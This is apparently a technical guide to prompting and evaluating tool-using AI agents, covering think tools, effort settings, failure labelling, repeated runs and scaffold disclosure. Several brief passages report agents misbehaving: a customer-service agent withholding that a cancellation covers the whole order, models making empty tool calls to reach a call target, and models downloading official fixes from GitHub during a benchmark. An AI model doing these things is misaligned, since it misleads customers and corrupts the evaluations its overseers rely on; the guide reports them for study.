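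Keeping the whole history eventually fills the context. When MiniMax tested its later M2.7 model on BrowseComp, its program discarded all replies and tool results once they took up more than 30% of the maximum context. The agent then effectively started the question again, whereas deleting only its thoughts would have left it with a list of unexplained actions.

### Whether demonstrations still help

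DeepSeek's 2025 technical report on R1, an early open-weight reasoning model, warned that few-shot prompts consistently lowered the model's performance. It advised users to describe the problem and the output format without examples. In the mathematics and science studies discussed in the previous section, worked solutions also tended to lower reasoning models' scores.

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, nevertheless calls examples one of the most reliable ways to steer format, tone and structure. It recommends using a few examples that closely match the real use, vary enough to avoid teaching accidental patterns, and are set off from the instructions by tags. The two pieces of advice are compatible if examples of reasoning and examples of format do different things. A worked solution adds little for a model already trained on thousands of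 hard problems, and may lead it to a worse method. A sample refund letter, however, shows the model a particular company's preferred format, which it can't learn from training.

House rules are a less obvious case, because applying them takes reasoning. The best evidence comes from an experiment Anthropic published in March 2025. Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which didn't think again after tool results, a "think" tool like the one Yao, Shinn and colleagues had tried on τ-bench. The tool's definition, reproduced in *The "think" tool* (Willison, 2025), has a single text field for a thought, so the tool is ReAct's `think:` command in the form of a function call.

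On the benchmark's airline tasks, the model succeeded in 37.0% of attempts with neither the tool nor extended thinking. This rose to 57.0% with the think tool and a prompt with examples of how to reason about the airline's policy. Without the examples, the tool did noticeably worse, at about the level of extended thinking. On the retail tasks, where the policy is simpler, the tool alone raised the success rate from 78.3% to 81.2%.

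The examples therefore seem to have produced much of the airline gain. They showed the model which rules to check and in what order, which it couldn't have known from training. But Anthropic didn't test the examples without the tool, so it is unclear whether the model needed to write the thoughts or only to read the examples. The comparison between ReAct and Act-only prompting left the same question open. The airline result is also uncertain because there were few tasks and many had known faults.

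Jiang and colleagues found that written skills worked better for newer agents than traces of the same runs, which points to the same conclusion. A skill can state a procedure without making the model follow someone else's reasoning line by line.

For a current model, a demonstration should show a decision and its outcome rather than sample reasoning. If a shop's system can cancel only whole orders, the prompt can state this rule and add one example in which a customer asks to cancel a single item and the agent explains the limit before taking any action. Examples are also still useful for showing format requirements that a schema can't express.

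Asking for ReAct's labelled thoughts in the reply can backfire. According to Anthropic, several recent Claude models might refuse requests meant to draw out their internal reasoning in the response. A prompt reused from 2022 that tells the model to begin each step with "Thought:" could look like such a request.

### Forcing the model to think

Anthropic let its model decide when to use the think tool. In *Thinking Is Not Telling*, Li, Oh and colleagues (2026) made five models use a think tool before every step. The table shows how this changed the single-attempt success rate, in percentage points. The first two columns are from τ-bench, and the third covers a set of phone tasks from another benchmark, ToolSandbox.

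| Model | Retail | Airline | Phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −4.4 | −8.0 | +2.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | −7.8 | +8.0 | −1.5 |
| GPT-5 | −5.2 | −8.7 | +3.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −7.5 | −0.7 | +0.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +2.9 | −4.7 | −1.1 |

Li and colleagues conclude that forced thinking has no consistent benefit. The customer-service results look slightly worse than that, with lower scores in eight of the ten comparisons. Each model attempted every task three times, giving 345 retail runs and 150 airline runs per condition. If the runs were independent, a difference would need to exceed about 7 points in retail or 11 in airline to rule out chance, and only the retail losses of GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 did. Reliability fell more, with GPT-4.1's chance of completing the same retail task twice dropping from 63.5% to 52.5%.

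One published example suggests how an agent's private reasoning can do harm. A customer wants to return some items and cancel a garden hose from a pending order. Without the think tool, the agent warns that it can cancel only the whole order, and the customer decides to keep the order. With the tool, the agent goes over the task in its thoughts but leaves the warning out of its reply, so the customer confirms the cancellation without knowing that it applies to the whole order.

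To test this explanation, Li and colleagues took failed runs and inserted the missing information into the agent's last reply before it first changed the database. This corrected the agent's next database change more often than making the reply longer or adding material from the thoughts. Prompting agents to disclose such information also reduced the losses from forced thinking. Developers of customer-facing agents can use that instruction whether or not the model thinks.

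Forced thinking has become harder to justify for other reasons too. Anthropic has since added a notice to its article, recommending extended thinking over the think tool in most cases. In *Think Tool*, a page of its documentation for building agents, Docker calls the tool unnecessary for models that can already reason internally and recommends it for smaller or older ones.

### Balancing thinking and acting

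An agent that thinks for too long may start to assume things it could have checked. In *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) describe running into this problem while building a scaffold to run models from several companies on programming tasks. They wanted each model to reason just enough to choose its next action and then get evidence from the environment, but they found no single prompt that achieved this for all the models.

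Claude models responded well to a numerical target, such as making at least 50 tool calls. With the same prompt, Gemini and Grok often made empty calls until they reached the number. For those models, a general instruction to use tools as much as possible worked better. The models also differed in which tools worked best. Grok 4.20 did poorly with one combined tool for viewing and editing files, and better with separate ones. These practical observations come from tuning one scaffold, but the empty calls are a good reason to retest a prompt after switching models.

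Yu and colleagues seem to recommend the opposite balance. Among the small models they trained with reinforcement learning, the strongest reasoned for longer and made fewer tool calls, and more than 70% of those calls succeeded. Weaker models called tools often after little reasoning, and more of those calls failed. This correlation may arise partly because better models need fewer calls.

Differences between the tasks also explain much of the disagreement. Yu and colleagues measured this on competition mathematics, where a code interpreter helps but a model can often reason its way to the answer without one. A programming agent can't deduce the contents of a file it hasn't opened. Reasoning can also displace tool use in mathematics. When Yu and colleagues started from a model already trained for long reasoning, its tool calls fell almost to zero as training went on. Fine-tuning the model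 first on trajectories with tool use prevented this, but the result was no better than training an ordinary model.

### Choosing the effort for each step

Many developers now control the amount of thinking with a setting instead of a prompt. Claude's effort setting, which has up to five levels from low to max, guides how often and how deeply the model thinks but doesn't set a fixed number of tokens. Anthropic advises developers to choose a level first and add instructions about thinking only if the result still isn't right.

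The best amount can change within a task. Extra thought before a calendar entry may prevent a wrong entry and several repairs, but it also uses up budget that later steps might need. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PORA*, trained a small controller to make this choice at each step. During training, their program saves the agent's state and completes the task from there twice, once with a short reasoning allowance for the next step and once with a long one. It then calculates

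q = Y_long − Y_short

g = (C_short − C_long) / Z

Y is the quality of the final result and C is the total processing from that step to the end. Z, normally the larger of the two processing totals, turns the saving into a proportion. A positive g means that thinking longer at that step reduced total processing.

The controller learns to predict both quantities from the history so far. When the agent is working on a new task, the controller computes

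U = Q + λ · G − p_O · O − p_H · H

Q and G are the predictions of q and g, and λ sets how much savings count relative to quality. O measures how much of the remaining budget the longer allowance would take up, and H measures how far the rest would fall short of what later steps need. The controller learns the weights p_O and p_H, and chooses the long allowance if U is zero or more. In the memory tests, the allowances were 128 and 1,024 tokens, with a total of 8,192 tokens for up to 20 rounds, so the agent could use the long allowance at most eight times.

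The table compares success rates, in per cent, for the agent with the controller and the same agent with a fixed allowance. The agent's model is Google's Gemma 4 31B in every case.

| Task | Always short | Always long | PORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, key-value store | 74.2 | 73.5 | 77.4 |
| Memory, vector store | 71.0 | 74.8 | 81.3 |
| Memory, running summary | 79.4 | 83.9 | 81.3 |
| Programming | 68.3 | 73.0 | 73.8 |
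| Customer service | 70.0 | 70.0 | 72.5 |
| Mathematics | 91.8 | 95.0 | 95.4 |

On every task, PORA did better than always thinking briefly. Its largest lead over always thinking at length was 6.5 points with the vector store, or about ten of 155 questions, followed by 3.9 points with the key-value store. The lead was only one or two problems in programming, customer service and mathematics, and with the running summary, always thinking at length did better. The savings in programming and mathematics are more persuasive. PORA used 50.6% fewer tokens than always thinking at length in programming and made 31.2% fewer model requests in mathematics.

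Yan and colleagues also report that PORA beat the best competing method on the memory tasks by 17 to 33 points. Most of that lead comes from the rest of their agent. With the key-value store, the best competitor scored 44.5%, while their agent scored 74.2% even when it used the short allowance throughout.

Changing Claude's effort level between requests makes the cached history unusable, because the setting is part of the prompt. Anthropic suggests keeping one level per conversation and asking for more thought in individual messages, for instance at planning steps. Some models also let developers change the effort level for a single message without losing the cache.

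### What to keep from ReAct and what to drop

The ReAct loop changes little for these models. The agent still needs real observations, a step limit, and a history that preserves its reasoning. Solving a few tasks by hand before writing the prompt is still worthwhile, even if the solutions never go into it, because it reveals missing tools and unwritten rules. Interleaved thinking provides ReAct's main idea, that an agent should reconsider its plan when new information arrives.

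If a model is already trained to reason and use tools, the developer can drop the labels for thoughts and observations, the stop sequence, the text parser and the worked examples of reasoning. The developer should also stop requiring a thought before every action, unless a test on the actual tasks shows that it helps. All of these remain useful for smaller or older models that lack this training.

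A sensible first prompt has clear tool descriptions, the developer's own rules with the reasons for them, and no demonstrations. The model runs at its default effort level. If the agent repeatedly misapplies a rule or gets a format wrong, the developer can first reword the instruction and then add a short example of the correct decision. If the agent interprets the rules correctly but overlooks their consequences, it is better to try a higher effort level.

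## Checking a finished agent

To check a finished agent, a developer has to read some trajectories to find out what to fix, because a success rate doesn't show why the agent fails. The developer then has to run enough tasks to tell whether the fix worked, because one run of a test gives only a rough estimate of the success rate.

### Labelling failures by hand

Yao and colleagues randomly sampled 50 correct and 50 incorrect HotpotQA trajectories each for ReAct and chain-of-thought, and labelled all 200 by hand. The table gives percentages of the correct and of the incorrect trajectories separately.

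| Outcome | Label | ReAct | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Sound reasoning and facts | 94 | 86 |
| Correct | Invented reasoning or facts | 6 | 14 |
| Incorrect | Reasoning error, including loops | 47 | 16 |
| Incorrect | Search found nothing useful | 23 | – |
| Incorrect | Invented reasoning or facts | 0 | 56 |
| Incorrect | Right answer, but no exact match | 29 | 28 |

With search, none of ReAct's failures came from made-up facts, but a larger share, 47%, came from bad reasoning. That figure is based on about 50 failures and has a margin of error of 14 points either way, so a sample this small can identify only the main problems. More than a quarter of the failures were scoring errors. A developer should set these aside first, because no change to the agent will fix them. The developer should also read some of the correct answers, since 6% of ReAct's relied on something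 the model had made up.

A language model can do much of the labelling. In a test by Zhou and colleagues on 42 trajectories, a model's labels agreed with those of two people 88.0% of the time on average, compared with 86.8% agreement between the two people. Counting trajectories is safer than counting steps. In one group of 75 failed trajectories, tool use made up 61.0% of all steps, but all the tool-use steps came from a single long run.

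### Six failures and their fixes

| Failure | How it looks | What to change first |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated steps | The same action again, or another attempt at a repair that has already failed | Detect repeats in the scaffold and return a message that explains what went wrong |
| Uninformative searches | Empty or irrelevant results, then a guess | Improve the tool, or have it suggest close matches |
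| Invented observations | A result that is missing from the tool's log | Correct the stop sequence, and check answers against the log |
| Invalid actions | An unknown tool, a missing argument or unreadable syntax | Use names the model knows, and return the correct syntax after an error |
| Copied details | A name or phrase that occurs in a demonstration but not in the task or observations | Replace the demonstration and rerun the task |
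| Imitated mistakes | An early error that keeps coming back | Correct the history, or restart from a short summary |

Identical repeated calls are easy to detect. *ToolMATH* (2026) counts a repeat whenever the agent calls the same tool with the same arguments again. Repeated failed repairs are harder to detect because each attempt differs slightly. For *PrefixGuard* (2026), reviewing agents examined 500 failed trajectories from four benchmarks. They found at least two failed attempts at the same repair in 119 trajectories, but repeated rejected calls in only 23. They couldn't assess 147 trajectories, so the 119 make up about a third of those they could.

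An agent that repeats itself doesn't always run out of budget. On one set of hard questions, Zhou and colleagues found repetition in 36.8% of wrong attempts with the OpenCode scaffold and 39.4% with ZeroClaw. The agent ran out of budget in 13.0% of wrong attempts with OpenCode and in none with ZeroClaw. A higher step limit would therefore not have helped in most of these attempts.

When searches fail, the developer can run the same queries by hand. If a person can't find the answer with the tool either, rewording the prompt won't help. Agents may also stop searching too soon. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) tested ten combinations of model and scaffold and found that failures often came from incomplete investigation or premature action. Some agents acted even when the experimenters withheld the decisive evidence, so it is worth checking what evidence an agent had when it took an important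 action.

Function calling makes it harder for a model to write a fake observation, because results arrive in separate messages. But its answer can still include a result that no tool returned. *Sentry* (2026) classifies such unsupported results as grounding failures. A program can check the numbers and names in the answer against the log.

Invalid actions can come from a small mismatch with the model's training. *Beyond Accuracy* (Su, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested Tongyi DeepResearch, a model fine-tuned on one fixed tool format. Renaming its `search` tool to `google_search_tool` broke its calls, and on a set of factual questions every trajectory contained a format error.

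A valid action can also do something the model didn't intend. Gupta and colleagues, who built a single scaffold to run coding models from several companies, call this the intent-execution gap. For example, a model may try to replace one occurrence of a function call, but the editing tool replaces them all. Their scaffold rejects ambiguous edits and lists the changes after each successful edit. It also cuts text from the middle of long outputs so that the final test results stay visible.

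To check whether an agent copied a detail from a demonstration, the developer can change that detail in the demonstration and rerun the task. If the agent's action changes in the same way, the detail came from the demonstration. This test would suit the Soyuz trajectory, in which the model repeated a sentence from a demonstration before giving the wrong verdict.

An agent's own mistakes can influence it like bad demonstrations. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls this self-conditioning: models make more errors when their context contains earlier ones. Asking the model to check its work did not fully solve the problem. Keeping only the most recent turns helped, but the test task didn't depend on older turns, and agent tasks rarely work that way. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), self-conditioning occurs in models of different sizes but disappears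 when they reason before answering.

*Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) measures how far mistakes spread by testing tool calls in two contexts, one with a correct history and one with the agent's own. If accuracy is much lower with the agent's own history, the developer should work on error recovery. If it is low with both histories, the tool or its description is a more likely cause.

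### Waste

A run can succeed and still be inefficient. Su, Huang and colleagues identify four patterns of inefficiency and report figures for each where it was clearest, so the figures are close to worst cases.

| Pattern | Model and task | Frequency | Cost multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works out the answer, then uses a tool to confirm it | Qwen3-235B, mathematics | 81% | 1.77 |
| Switches between kinds of tools | DeepSeek-V3.1, research questions | 59% | 2.42 |
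| Uses a tool badly and gets an error or no result | Qwen2.5-72B, competition mathematics | 33% | 2.15 |
| Breaks the tool format | Tongyi DeepResearch, factual questions | 100% | Not given |

The research questions required both searching and calculation, so switching tools isn't necessarily wasteful. Su, Huang and colleagues count DeepSeek's switching as waste because the model was not clearly more accurate than similar models that switched less.

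They measure cost as

PTE = Σ_i (P_i + γ · L_i · D_i)

PTE stands for "prefill token equivalents". In turn i, P_i is the number of tokens the model reads, L_i is the length of the context, and D_i is the number of tokens the model writes. γ depends on the model and the hardware. For Qwen3-32B it is 0.002, so writing 500 tokens after a context of 10,000 adds 0.002 × 10,000 × 500 = 10,000 units, as much as reading the whole context again. The formula assumes that the cache is lost after each tool call, so it overstates PTE when caching works.

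Wrong runs usually cost more than correct ones, even on problems of similar difficulty, so unusually expensive runs are good ones to read first. But cost is a poor substitute for reading the runs, because its correlation with accuracy was only −0.04 after controlling for difficulty.

### Whether thoughts govern actions

The thought before a bad action may not fully explain it, because the same thought can lead to different actions. Kang, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning*, took the first thought from failed runs of an agent and had the model write the next tool call 16 times. A language model then grouped the calls by purpose. On average, the 16 calls fell into 2.9 to 3.4 groups, depending on the tool. For about 30% of thoughts, all 16 calls fell into one group.

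Failed runs may involve more uncertainty than usual, and the number of groups depends on how finely the judging model divides them. Comparing this result with the result for calls made after 16 newly generated thoughts would show how much a thought narrows the choice of call.

A thought can strongly influence the next action even when it leaves several actions open. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, had agents move files but forbade them to touch locked ones. They made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, then gave the agent the reasoning it had written for the other history. With the reasoning it had written for the locked version, the agent never moved the locked file. With reasoning written for the unlocked version, Qwen3-8B moved it in 43 of 114 pairs and Qwen3.5-9B in 41 of 104. The models moved the file about as often when it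 was actually unlocked (45 and 41 pairs).

The content of the reasoning mattered too. When Qwen3-8B tried to move or delete a file, it broke the rule in 49% of attempts with no reasoning, 47% with filler of the same length and 6% with its own reasoning. Changing only the statements about the lock altered the action in just one pair, which suggests that the agent followed the plan in its reasoning more than the stated facts. Anyone who corrects a false fact in a thought should therefore also correct the plan based on it.

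With one exception, when a file's lock had changed during the task, swapping the reasoning had little effect on Qwen3.5-9B, though it still redirected Qwen3-8B. Both are small models from the same developer, so the influence may be stronger or weaker in other models.

The text of a thought may also state a decision later than the model makes it. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, interrupted gpt-oss-20b at many points while it reasoned about its next move in a grid, and measured which move it would choose. Its preference changed six times on average, then settled about halfway through the reasoning. In 753 decisions where the model clearly committed to a move in its text, the preference had almost always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens. The first half of the reasoning therefore seems to have shaped the choice, while much of the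 rest left it unchanged.

In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) distinguished a mismatch between a poker-playing agent's reasoning and its stated decision from a mismatch between its stated decision and its action. When agents wrote their decision on a labelled line, their action differed from it in only 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. A program that guessed the decision from phrases in the reasoning reported mismatches in 26.4% and 22.0% of cases, mostly because the reasoning mentioned several options.

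However, the stated decision often didn't follow from the reasoning. In one hand, Haiku estimated a 42% chance of winning, stated a rule that required it to raise, and then decided to call because its hand was only marginally strong. Misapplying rules in this way caused about a third of Haiku's classifiable errors, and 99.5% of these errors were too cautious. Telling the model to apply the rule mechanically reduced them from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%.

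An agent's stated decision is therefore good evidence of what it is about to do, but the reasoning before it is weaker evidence of why. To test whether part of a thought led to an action, a developer can change that part, generate the next action ten or more times, and compare the results with those from the original thought. This isn't possible with models that return only a summary of their reasoning, and the summary may leave out the part that affected the action.

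### Repeated runs

Scores vary because models behave differently from run to run, some tasks are harder than others, and prompts differ. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends measuring variation between runs separately from variation between tasks. Variation between prompts needs its own test, since the choice and layout of few-shot examples can change a score considerably.

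One workable design combines three sets of demonstrations, two orderings of each set, and two wordings of the instructions, for a total of 12 prompts. The agent runs each task once with every prompt, and several more times with one of them. The repeated runs show how much of the spread in scores could be due to chance. The report should give the average, the standard deviation, and the lowest and highest scores.

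The same agent can score very differently when it is rerun. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), one agent scored 62%, 69% and 76% in three attempts at diagnosing the causes of system faults. For agents using the weaker of two models, 32% to 36% of cases were solved in some runs but not in others. The stronger model mainly made success more consistent. It reduced the share of cases with mixed results to 7% or 8%, but raised the share solved at least once by only two to seven points.

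A common measure of consistency is pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all k runs of a task. If each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass^k = p^k

If an agent succeeds on 70% of runs, the chance that four runs all succeed (pass^4) is 0.7⁴ = 24%. The chance that at least one of the four succeeds (pass@4) is 1 − 0.3⁴ = 99%. Pass^k suits an agent that customers rely on, while pass@k suits one whose failed attempts are easy to detect and discard.

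An agent that averages 70% on single attempts can have a pass^4 between 24% and 70%. It is 24% if every attempt at every task has an independent 70% chance of success, and 70% if the agent always succeeds on 70% of tasks and always fails on the rest. Real agents fall in between. On τ-bench's airline tasks, GPT-4o with function calling had a single-attempt rate of 42.0%. Raising that to the fourth power gives 3%, but its measured pass^4 was 20.0%. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) also warns that this formula often fails because runs aren't independent. It is better to measure pass^k directly.

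With n runs of a task and c successes, the standard estimate is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes:

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

If an agent succeeds in six of eight runs on a task, the estimated chance that four runs all succeed is C(6, 4) / C(8, 4) = 15/70 = 21%, where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from c. Raising 6/8 to the fourth power would give 32%, but this method tends to overestimate the chance. The developer then averages the first estimate over all tasks.

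When runs of the same task diverge, comparing their steps can help explain why. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) separates the order in which an agent uses its tools from the arguments it gives them. The first step where a failed run and a successful run use different tools is a good place to start reading.

### How many tasks

Suppose one prompt succeeds on 60% of tasks and another on 70%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, with separate tasks for each prompt, a developer needs

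n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

n = 7.84 · (0.24 + 0.21) / 0.01 ≈ 350

tasks per prompt. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number.

Running both prompts on the same tasks requires fewer. If d is the share of tasks that one prompt completes and the other doesn't, then

n = 7.84 · [d − (p₁ − p₂)²] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If the better prompt gains 15% of tasks and loses 5%, the two prompts' results differ on 20% of tasks (d = 0.20), and the developer needs about 150 tasks. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) used paired tests on software problems. They had a 50% chance of detecting a difference of about 12 percentage points with 45 tasks, and an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about five points with 445.

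More runs of the same tasks don't fully replace more tasks. Let B be the variance between tasks and W the variance between runs of a task. With n tasks and m runs of each, the standard error of the average is

√[(B + W/m) / n]

If the variance between tasks (B) is 0.14 and the variance between runs of the same task (W) is 0.07, running 100 tasks once each gives a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. Running each of those tasks four times reduces it only to 4.0, while using the same 400 runs on 400 different tasks reduces it to 2.3. Reruns are more useful when comparing two prompts on the same tasks, because much of the variation in task difficulty cancels out. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses paired tests over repeated runs to find individual tasks on which an agent has become more or less consistent, since an average can hide these changes.

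### A score for the model and scaffold together

A published score measures a model in a particular scaffold, which many recent papers call a harness. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that the scaffold often matters more on long tasks than the choice between comparable leading models. On the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, a difference of 9.5 points. Six leading models in the standard scaffold differed by only 4.9 points.

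Much of this evidence comes from leaderboards that don't show how much a score varies when the same agent is run again. Liu and Han measured this by running seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, then rerunning them. On 45 hard tasks, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning with the same scaffold. On the larger set, they could rule out a difference of more than five points in eight of the twelve comparisons between scaffolds.

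The exceptions depended on the model. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode was eight to nine points behind the other scaffolds, apparently because it didn't continue responses that reached the output limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, it was 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent. Good general scaffolds often perform alike, but a poor match between scaffold and model can still lower scores a lot. These results don't support a general rule that scaffolds matter more than models.

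Gupta and colleagues' results also suggest that one good scaffold can work with many models. Their scaffold matched or exceeded 61 of 66 published scores, with five runs per model and every failure counted, though it included small adjustments for each model family.

The scaffold can also affect which model scores highest. In *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), four models handled cases under banking conduct rules. One model ranked first with a reviewer checking its work (93.6% correct) and last when it had to search for the policy (82.1%). The models' confidence intervals overlap, so the exact order is uncertain.

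*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a range from scaffolds that make every critical decision and leave the model to fill in templates, to scaffolds that leave everything to the model. The first kind can produce high scores while hiding differences between models.

Conditions outside the prompt also affect scores. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, removing time and memory limits raised scores on a command-line benchmark by roughly 5% to 10%. They also found that the public SWE-bench Pro containers included later versions of the code, which inflated some scores by up to 6.9%. In Liu and Han's early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the official fix from GitHub in 71% of their trials. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked network access.

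### What a report should disclose

*MedicalHarness* (2026) keeps the tasks, model version, serving software, context window, deadline and random seeds fixed when it compares scaffolds. Anyone reproducing an agent's score needs these details and several more:

- **Model:** the exact version, provider or serving software, context window, sampling settings and effort level.
- **Scaffold:** its version, the full prompt and tool definitions, the parser, and the rules for retrying, shortening the history and stopping. Limits on steps, tokens, time and memory belong here too.
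- **Demonstrations:** their full text and order, how the program chose them, and whether any resemble the test tasks. If the program retrieves them, others need the whole pool.
- **Tasks:** which ones the agent attempted, which ones the developer excluded and why, and whether the agent had internet access or could find solutions in its files.
- **Memory:** any files or lessons the agent kept from one task to the next.
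- **Scoring:** the scoring program, the number of runs per task, and how the score treats crashes, timeouts and retries. Zhou and colleagues record wrong answers, failed runs and missing scores separately, and a retry doesn't count as an extra attempt.
- **Results:** the average with its confidence interval, pass^k, the spread across prompts and reruns, and the cost including failed runs.

The outcome of every run should be public, along with the trajectories if privacy allows. Other researchers can then run paired tests and check whether the failures came from the agent or the scorer.
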